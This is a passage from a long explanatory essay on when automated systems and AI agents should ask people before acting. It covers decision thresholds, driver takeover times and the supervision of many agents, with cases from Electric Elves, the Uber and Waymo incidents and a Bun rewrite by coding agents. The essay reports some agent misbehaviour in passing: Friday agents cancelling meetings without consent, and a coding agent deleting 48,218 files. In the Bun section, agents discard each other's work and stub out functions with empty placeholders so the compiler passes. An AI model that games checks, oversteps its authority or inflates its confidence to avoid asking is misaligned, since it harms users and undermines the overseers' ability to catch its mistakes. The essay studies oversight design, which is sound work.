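| 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Act |

There are now two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at cost of asking ÷ gain, which is 0.2. Acting becomes better than asking at 1 − (cost of asking ÷ loss), which is about 0.98. So a system that can ask should be more reluctant to act alone than one that cannot. If the cost of asking were more than 0.9 points, asking would never be the best choice.

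The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

LookOut could also do part of the job. When it could not work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a coding agent could list the files it would delete before deleting any.

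### How long should an agent wait for an answer?

If a user did not answer LookOut's question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Treating silence as a refusal is reasonable when the user then only has to open the calendar by hand, but it may not be when other people are waiting for the decision.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe this problem in Electric Elves, a system from around 2000 that assisted their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. If the user seemed to be running late for a meeting, Friday had to decide whether to tell the others that the user was not coming. The user could usually make this decision better than Friday, but might not reply while the others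 waited in the meeting room.

The first version learned from its users' past choices when to decide and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time waiting with it. The researchers then had Friday decide for itself after five minutes without a reply. When they ran this version around the clock, several things went wrong:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
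- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single decision to ask or act is too rigid. They proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which plan a sequence of steps in advance:

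| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the human and waits for as long as it takes |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HDHA | Asks, postpones the meeting to buy time, keeps waiting, then decides |

(They call this adjustable autonomy, but because the agent chooses when to hand over and take back control, it is closer to what Tessier and Dehais call adaptive autonomy.)

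The best length of wait depends on how quickly the cost of delay rises. At any moment, waiting one more minute is worthwhile if:

chance of a reply in that minute × advantage of the user's decision > extra cost of delay in that minute

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points more than Friday's. Delay does more harm the longer people sit waiting, losing 0.25 points a minute after one minute, 0.5 after two, and so on. Users at their desks took five minutes to reply on average, so the chance of a reply in any minute is about one in five, and waiting another minute gains about 2 points on average. Friday should stop waiting after eight minutes, when delay also loses 2 points a minute. Users contacted on a handheld computer took an hour on average, so waiting another minute gains only about 0.17 points, and Friday should stop after 40 seconds. Slow repliers get less time because they are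 unlikely to reply before the harm from delay outweighs the gain from waiting.

If each minute of delay does the same harm and brings the same chance of a reply, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as it was at the start. So if the agent was right to wait at first, it should never take the decision back.

Postponing the meeting reduces the harm done by waiting for the user's reply, but it causes some annoyance. It helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who replies quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who rarely replies won't use it. Each further postponement is also more annoying than the last, which the agent that made almost 50 postponements did not account for.

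The same reasoning explains why the five-minute rule failed. The rule works well only when Friday's decision is nearly as good as the user's, and for the meeting with the director the user's was far better. The researchers replaced it with a Markov decision process, a planning method that looks ahead at possible replies and silences and chooses the sequence of actions with the best expected result. It could also delay asking until closer to the meeting, when users can better predict whether they will be on time. The new system made many thousands of decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system.

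An agent that wants to delete an old test copy at night is in a much easier position than Friday is. The folder will still be there in the morning, so waiting for an answer does almost no harm. If the agent needs the folder's name for a new copy, it can rename the old one, which gives the person more time to answer, as postponing a meeting does.

### Who should have the last word on the runway?

A pilot whose engine fails during take-off must decide immediately whether to stop or continue. Before each flight, the crew works out a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, understand it, decide, and pull back the throttles.

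Inagaki asked whether the pilot or a computer should make this decision. He compared the expected loss from each, given that an alarm has gone off. The alarm may be false. The pilot may hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Wrong decisions and late ones both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances.

Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a needless stop counts as 1 point of harm, and the computer stops the aircraft at every alarm. The pilot recognises every false alarm but hesitates too long in 5% of real failures. Hesitating counts as only 0.1 points far below V1, because plenty of runway remains, but 20 points just below V1, because the aircraft may run off the end.

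| Speed | Share of alarms that are real | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 90% | 0.10 | Less than 0.01 |
| Just below V1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Just below V1 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The pilot should decide when there is time, and the computer should decide when there is almost none, unless the alarm is so unreliable that the pilot's judgement is worth the risk of hesitation. Inagaki's analysis divides authority in a similar way. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has failed. In between, it depends on the situation.

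This conflicts with a principle many engineers accept, that a human operator must always have the final authority. One way to save the principle is to make the pilot's decision easier. The pilot has to interpret the usual alarm, "Engine failure", because it means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it. Inagaki calculated that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead. But when he and two colleagues tested such improvements in an experiment, decisions were still less accurate than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

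There are still good reasons for the principle. Computers fail or receive false data, and an operator who cannot overrule a computer has to worry about it while doing the job. On the 737 MAX, MCAS received false data, and an analysis like Inagaki's would probably have left final authority with the pilots, who had minutes to act rather than a second or two.

The opposing argument, which Inagaki takes from the engineer William Rouse, is that people have the least attention to spare when they most need help. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. Experiments support both sides. In one that Inagaki describes, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to switch the automation on. In others, letting the computer choose worked better if the workload might rise suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation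 on even when they were supposed to.

The principle is therefore a sensible default, but it needs exceptions. There is a good case for giving a machine final authority when the person cannot react in time, the machine's information is reliable, and nobody can pause the process. That authority can be limited. For example, an automatic system for combat aircraft warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. People can still decide in advance when such a system may act, even though they give up the decision in the moment.

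AI agents rarely meet all of these conditions. A coding agent, for example, can usually stop partway through a job to give a person time to think, which an aircraft cannot do during takeoff. Inagaki's argument is therefore a better reason to let software halt a suspicious deletion without asking than to let an agent carry one out without asking.

### Learning when to ask

LookOut and Friday both learned when to involve their users, and both show how hard it is to get the right examples. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If only a tenth of a user's real messages are relevant, a program trained this way will overestimate p unless its designer corrects for the difference. LookOut kept learning from whether users opened the calendar soon after reading a message. Friday asked its users whether they wanted it to make similar decisions alone in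 future, but applied their answers to cases that were not similar enough.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem "learning to defer". The machine estimates how likely it and the person each are to make an error on the case at hand, and hands over if the person's chance is lower by enough to justify the interruption. This requires a record of what people decide in different kinds of cases. The record has gaps because an agent that acts without asking doesn't learn what the user would have said, and a mistake that nobody notices is recorded as a success. Occasionally asking about actions that seem safe would help fill the gaps, but it would also interrupt the user more often.

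When several people could answer, the agent also has to choose whom to ask. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) deals with robots that fail and need an operator's help. According to the paper, most methods of dividing work between people and robots assess everyone's abilities once and assign tasks in advance, which does not suit unpredictable failures. Some methods adapt to people's workload but don't account for their skill. Skill matters too, because a free operator who does not understand the fault may be less useful than a busy one who does.

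### When the numbers are wrong

For all these calculations, someone has to put a value on each outcome, which is manageable for an unwanted calendar window but much harder for lost work. Suppose a right deletion gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 10,000, and asking a question still loses 0.2. The agent should then delete without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 50,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 150,000 similar deletions without an error, so it would be simpler to make the agent ask every time.

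The value of asking depends on how reliably the user answers. In the earlier example, where the user always answered correctly, asking was the best choice for any p between 0.20 and 0.98. If the user still approves every action they want but also approves half of those they don't, that range shrinks to between about 0.85 and 0.96. Below it, the agent should do nothing, because it can't rely on the user to stop a mistake. Above it, the agent should act without asking, because the answer adds too little to justify the interruption. A designer who wrongly assumes that users answer carefully will therefore have the agent ask about many actions it should not propose at all.

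The machine must also be calibrated, so that when it reports a probability of 90%, it is right nine times out of ten. An agent that reports 99% but is right only 80% of the time will act without asking and lose an average of 1 point per action. If it asked each time, it would gain 0.6 points.

Even a calibrated agent can estimate the probability of the wrong thing. Claude Code was right that the old test copy should be deleted, but wrong about what deleting it would do. So p should be the probability that the user wants the action's actual effects. How well the agent can estimate that depends on its understanding of both the files and the user.

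Finally, the calculations assume that the machine's estimate of p can be trusted. The agent uses its own estimate to decide whether to ask, so in practice it controls when the user gets a say. If its training rewarded finishing tasks and did not penalise lucky guesses, it may have learned to overestimate p. Letting the user set a stricter threshold won't help much if the agent then reports a higher probability.

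Electric Elves had a better safeguard, which let users forbid or require particular actions whatever the calculation recommended. Scerri and colleagues added it because users sometimes wanted to be certain that an agent would consult them. A rule that Friday must never cancel a meeting with the director works however confident Friday is, provided the software enforces it outside the agent's reasoning.

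## How long does a person need to take control back?

A rule that sends a decision back to a person works only if the person can deal with it in time. Researchers have measured this mostly in cars, where a takeover (a person's resumption of control from a machine) may have to happen within seconds. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver writes a message on a phone. Roadworks have closed the lane ahead, and the car sounds an alarm. The driver now has to:

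1. notice the alarm and recognise it as a request to take over
2. look up at the road and the mirrors
3. understand that the lane is closed and see whether there is room in the next one
4. decide whether to brake or change lanes
5. put down the phone, reach for the controls and act
6. steady the car in its new lane at a suitable speed.

These steps can overlap. The alarm alone is enough to make a driver grab the wheel, so the driver may be holding it before understanding anything about the road.

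### The first touch comes early

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. Takeover time ran from the alarm, or from the event that required a takeover if there was no alarm, to the driver's first action. Many of the studies defined that action as turning the wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, so a startled jerk of the wheel would count. Some experiments found that drivers with little time or a demanding mental task reacted quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard.

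A driver can take hold of the wheel within seconds, but steering well takes longer because it depends on feedback. The driver has to see how the car responds to one movement before correcting it with the next, and can only do this after the car has handed over control. In a 2014 simulator study at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. The Air France co-pilot also had his hands on the controls within seconds, but he never worked out what the aircraft was doing.

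### What slows drivers down

The 129 studies produced 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers differ, so we can't use it to work out how long the slowest driver in a hundred would need.

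Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
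| An audible request instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Most of the studies tested each person more than once, and people took over faster the second time, so the results are hard to compare with real driving. A driver whose car has not asked for help in months is closer to a first-time participant, and probably slower than the overall average. The traffic result is uncertain, because *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports shorter takeover times in heavier traffic. Perhaps traffic gives drivers more to check but also makes them hurry.

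Drivers also take longer to resume control when they have more time. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly those with eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, the car gave a 60-second countdown and people took over after 19.8 seconds on average. They could have gone faster, but a driver with time to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, which is what we would want. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and not to treat a short takeover time as a goal. Predictable handovers also help. In the Leeds study, drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away.

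These numbers may not apply exactly on real roads, because only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator might react more slowly because they know they cannot get hurt, or faster because they know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than the exact number of seconds, which seems right. Holding a phone should delay a driver's takeover on a motorway too, though not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

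The averages also leave out people who never responded. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish how much warning is safe.

A car that lets its driver look away will often have to hand control back to someone who is busy. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that people in highly automated cars completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a dashboard display as people driving by hand. Their awareness of the road got worse when they took up other tasks. It could improve if they were motivated or instructed to watch the road, but few people would buy such a car for that purpose.

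### Ten seconds, then the car stops

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for cars that keep their lane and speed on a motorway without the driver watching, which is level 3 on the SAE scale. In the January 2023 text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees international vehicle rules, such a car may drive itself at up to 130 km/h. When it needs the driver, it must proceed as follows:

1. It shows a visual warning, together with a sound or a physical signal such as a vibration, and keeps driving.
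2. Within four seconds it makes the warning more insistent, and adds a physical signal if there was none.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. A severe failure is an exception, and the car may then begin at once.
4. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which for a car that cannot change lanes by itself is the lane it is in.

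Ten seconds is well above the average of 2.72 seconds. One review cited by Zhang and colleagues judged ten seconds adequate, while another considered anything under seven too short for a fully distracted driver. But ten seconds is only about a quarter of the time drivers in the Leeds study needed to steady the car.

The ten seconds matter less than they seem to, because the regulation does not rely on the driver to take over within that time. If the system has advance information that the motorway is about to end, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point even if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 to stop at 4 m/s², so it must make the request more than 520 metres in advance. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, and must brake or swerve by itself if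 a collision is imminent. These protections are weakest during a severe failure, when the car may no longer be able to do all this and the driver may get much less than ten seconds.

The regulation also deals with drivers who touch the wheel before they are ready. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. A driver can still override the car by steering or braking firmly enough, but the car may weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision.

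Even before it requests a takeover, the car must keep checking that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and, after at most 15 seconds, issues a takeover request. When a request begins, the car must also cut off films or games on its own screens. It can't cut off a phone in the driver's hand, even though holding a device is among the things that most slow drivers in taking back control.

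On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4, with more training for users to prevent misuse.

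Carmakers have been less keen on level 3 itself. Mercedes-Benz celebrated beating its German rivals to a car that lets the driver look away, but has since backed off, the Israeli motoring site iCar reported in November 2026. Its newest American system steers from door to door and allows hands-free driving on highways, but the driver must still watch the road. That makes it level 2, where the driver has to notice trouble and may get no request to take over. Bierenkoven writes in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California get the system in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027.

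### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, and she could take control at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. The US investigators reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

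| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | It changed the classification several times, and each time disregarded her earlier movement when predicting her path |
| 1.2 s | It determined that a collision was imminent, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |
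| 0.02 s | The operator turned the wheel |

The operator pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after the impact. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies. If even full braking could not prevent a collision, the software would only sound the alarm and slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

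The operator had spent much of the trip glancing down at her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. She turned the wheel within roughly a second, faster than the average in the driving studies. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for any driver to take over.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Once the operator looked away from the road, she still had the authority to intervene but no longer had enough time. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber most needed to plan for a lapse of attention like this one, which came after the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without serious trouble.

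### Coming back to an AI agent after hours of its work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move an online shop's records to a new database, and returns six hours later to find it asking whether to merge two customer accounts that share an email address. The programmer goes through the same steps as the driver: noticing the message, opening the session, finding out what the agent has moved so far, deciding, replying, and checking that the shop still works.

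Drivers and programmers probably spend the time it takes to regain control on different steps. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while the programmer has to reconstruct six hours of changes from files and logs. If the agent changed 3,000 lines of code and the programmer can carefully read 300 an hour, reading them all would take ten hours, longer than the agent spent on the job.

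There seems to be no equivalent of the 129 driving studies for AI agents, but there is some evidence on related kinds of work. In 2011 Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers returning to a task started editing within a minute only about a tenth of the time. Usually they first looked through other parts of the code. Those programmers were resuming their own work, and picking up an agent's work probably takes longer because the programmer has to learn things they never knew, but this is an inference.

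Other parts of the comparison are also inference. Like the driver's first touch of the wheel, a quick "yes, merge them" shows that the programmer has noticed the question, but not that they have understood it. An agent that can foresee the problem should look for duplicate accounts before it moves anything, just as the car alerts the driver before the motorway ends. If nobody answers, the agent needs its own minimum risk manoeuvre. Stopping immediately could leave half of the shop's orders in each database, so it may have to finish or undo the current step first. It can then usually wait until the programmer has read enough, so the ten-second figure does not apply.

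A good handover note could shorten the time a person spends reading before taking over. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that had trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format: how ill the patient is, a summary, what remains to be done, and what to do if things go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, and the spoken handovers took no longer than before. The study compared the hospitals before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed.

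A coding agent could write such a note and ask the programmer to restate the plan before it continues. But the note can only be as accurate as the agent's understanding, so it would not have revealed Claude Code's mistake about the junctions.

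## How many machines can one person supervise?

A programmer who needs ten hours to catch up with one coding agent cannot supervise many of them. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives a formula for how many robots one person can handle. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

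In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot drives in the direction the user has set and stops when it reaches a tree or a rock. The time it spends driving is the neglect time. The interaction time covers everything the user does before the robot moves again: choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning a way round the obstacle and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out the situation is probably the biggest limit on how many robots a person can handle.

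Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or 6. While the first robot works alone, the user can help five others for two minutes each, and by then the first needs help again.

Six is an upper limit, because it leaves the user no free time and assumes that no two robots ever need help at once. Interaction time and neglect time also change with the arrangement. Each extra robot increases interaction time, because the user has more robots to choose between and more situations to remember. Users who don't trust a robot step in early, which shortens neglect time. Designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot, since it then takes longer to reach a tree, but this doesn't help if the robot needs to arrive quickly.

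### Adding the time machines spend waiting

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the formula. A machine may wait because the person is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed that this one needs help.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes for the user to notice it and another minute in the queue, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original number.

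Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, while waiting in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, the predicted number of aircraft fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

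Ordering the queue better would therefore have saved little time, since a machine doesn't join the queue until someone notices that it needs help. But helping people notice isn't simple. One version of the software forecast busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain, but unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both the quieter and the busier sessions.

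### Why queues grow so fast

Suppose requests for help arrive at random and take two minutes on average, though some take much longer. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = handling time × (share of time busy ÷ share of time free)

| Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait | Time to clear a ten-minute backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
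| 70% | 5 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 200 minutes |

The last column explains the steep rise. Supervisors who fall behind can catch up only in time that would otherwise be free. At 90% that is six minutes an hour, so ten minutes of extra work takes 100 minutes to clear, and more may arrive in the meantime.

This formula suits a large fleet, where requests keep coming however many machines are already waiting. With only six robots, waits are shorter because a waiting robot can't make another request. But if their neglect times also vary at random around ten minutes, a robot waits almost three minutes on average each time it needs help. About four of the six are then working at any moment, compared with five if the timing were perfect.

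Operators also perform worse as they get close to being busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If each robot needs two minutes of the operator's time in every twelve, a 70% limit allows four robots.

The assumption that requests arrive at random is still fairly optimistic. Six requests spaced evenly over an hour cause no waiting. If all six arrive together, the first robot gets help at once, the last waits ten minutes, and the six wait 30 minutes in total. With twelve simultaneous requests, the total is 132 minutes. The average number of requests per hour is therefore a poor predictor of delay. Machines that share a road, a network or software often run into trouble at the same time. Barnes and colleagues point out that neglect time and interaction time are useful only if the demands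 on a supervisor's attention are predictable, which in combat they often aren't.

### Consent and veto with several aircraft

When a supervisor can't keep up, machines under management by consent wait for approval, which slows the work. Under management by exception, they go ahead, so some actions get no review.

For example, suppose a machine gives its supervisor 30 seconds to object, and the supervisor spends 90% of the time on tasks that take exactly two minutes. The supervisor has a 90% chance of being in the middle of a task when the 30 seconds begin, and that task has a 75% chance of having more than 30 seconds left. Unless the supervisor interrupts the task, the time to object will run out in about two out of three cases.

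Experiments have given conflicting results about which rule works better. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised up to four simulated aircraft. The consent rule produced the best performance, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust.

In the experiment with 12 participants, by contrast, management by exception performed best on several measures (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*). In that version, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. However, the aircraft also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often than in the other versions. Since only three people used this version,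 one careless operator could account for much of the difference. The experiment also did not test consent directly, because in the other three versions the operators themselves gave the orders to arm and fire.

Aircraft also spent significantly longer both in the queue and unnoticed when operators were under more time pressure. In the busier session, two or three changes of plan sometimes arrived within a minute. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that operators performed well with any version of the software when the workload was low, but that performance fell when it was high. Testing only at a low workload could therefore make almost any arrangement look safe.

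Requiring the operator's consent does not reliably prevent wrong strikes either. The review describes an experiment by Dunlap in which operators got used to accepting the aircraft's proposals, which were usually correct. With more automation, they hit more things that were not targets. Dunlap tested groups of four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four.

Across the studies in the review, people handled four or five aircraft when the aircraft needed their consent to act, and eight to twelve when the aircraft did more without approval. This difference is not a strong argument for giving up consent, because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies of very different tasks, and most of those studies relied on expert opinion to judge whether operators were coping.

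In the study with the highest number, one person could supervise twelve cruise missiles that navigated entirely by themselves. The reviewers classed the mission decisions in that study as management by consent, meaning the system needed a person's approval before acting. The high number may therefore have come from automating navigation while people kept control over the targets. A coding agent could follow the same pattern by editing a test copy freely and asking before it changes the live website.

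### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a member of staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe.

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), states that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

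According to a summary of a later public hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three Waymo cars also hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline that first responders use to get stopped cars moved.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The precaution failed when one cause made many cars ask at once. Suppose ten members of staff each need a minute per request, so that together they can answer 600 an hour. If 900 arrive in an hour, 300 are left over at the end of it, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. The wait keeps growing until the requests slow down. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo's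 account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times.)

Waiting also became more harmful. A car that pauses briefly for confirmation at a quiet junction does little harm, but one that has to wait while the supervisor handles other cars' requests can block an ambulance.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over and park. It then began updating them with information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The update lengthens neglect time in the formula and should shorten the queue in the next power cut. It won't necessarily help if some other event leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. For that, Waymo would need spare staff, who would have little to do on most days, or cars that can get out of the way before requesting help.

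### One engineer and 64 coding agents

AI agents can overload their supervisors in the same way. One concern in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is that oversight could become overloaded before people can intervene.

Suppose a coding agent writes 400 lines in ten minutes, and a programmer needs an hour to review them. Fan-out is 10 ÷ 60 + 1, or about 1.17, so a programmer who reads everything can supervise only one agent, which spends most of its time waiting. Slowing down the robot raised fan-out, but making the agent twice as fast lowers it to 1.08.

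Some engineers now supervise far more than one agent. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines in a language called Zig. Agents running on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rewrote it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, in 11 days with Sumner as the one supervising engineer. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product.)

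A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours to read 535,000 lines, or roughly 120 hours a day for 11 days. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up with them would take 195 such readers.

About 64 agents were working at the busiest times. If each had needed two minutes of Sumner's attention at a time, then by the fan-out formula each would have had to work alone for more than two hours in between. Sumner watched up to four automated workflows, each running 16 agents, rather than helping agents one by one. When something went wrong, he usually had the workflow's instructions changed. For example, about two minutes into an early run, agents began issuing commands that hid or discarded each other's work. He had the workflow forbid those commands, which corrected all the agents at once. The formula assumes that every machine needs separate attention,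 so it underestimates how many machines one person can supervise when one correction applies to all of them.

Other checks replaced most of the reading:

- **Reviewing agents.** At least two other instances of Claude examined each change. They saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. Another instance then made the corrections.
- **The compiler.** This program turns code into something a computer can run, and it rejects certain kinds of mistake. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves.
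- **Tests.** Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million individual checks. Its authors had written it in a third language, so it worked on both the old and the new version. Sumner accepted the new version only after it had passed every test on all six platforms, and he made sure that no tests were being skipped.
- **Sumner's own reading.** He read the guides that the agents followed, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and compared much of the old and new code side by side.

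No single check would have been enough. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. The compiler accepted these, so he gave the reviewing agents a rule for rejecting such workarounds. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents whose work they checked, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

The new version still introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program worked in the developers' debug builds but failed for users.

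Nineteen known faults are few for a program of this size, but the job was unusually easy to check. The old version defined what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. A team building something new would also have to write the tests, and if agents wrote them, someone would have to check the tests too.

The agents also worked on a separate branch, a copy of the project that doesn't affect the main version until someone merges it. Sumner could have discarded all their work on the tenth day, so he had much less need to catch each mistake as it happened. The developer who lost 48,218 files had only one agent to supervise, but its mistakes took effect immediately.

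## How do people stay in charge of machines that act in fractions of a second?

Sumner's agents wrote code far faster than he could read it, but none of it reached Bun's users until he merged it. Machines that trade shares, protect reactors, pull aircraft away from the ground or intercept missiles act too quickly for anyone to review each action before it takes effect. People control these machines mainly by deciding beforehand what they may do and what will stop them.

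### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through orders it never meant to send. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. Two years later it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
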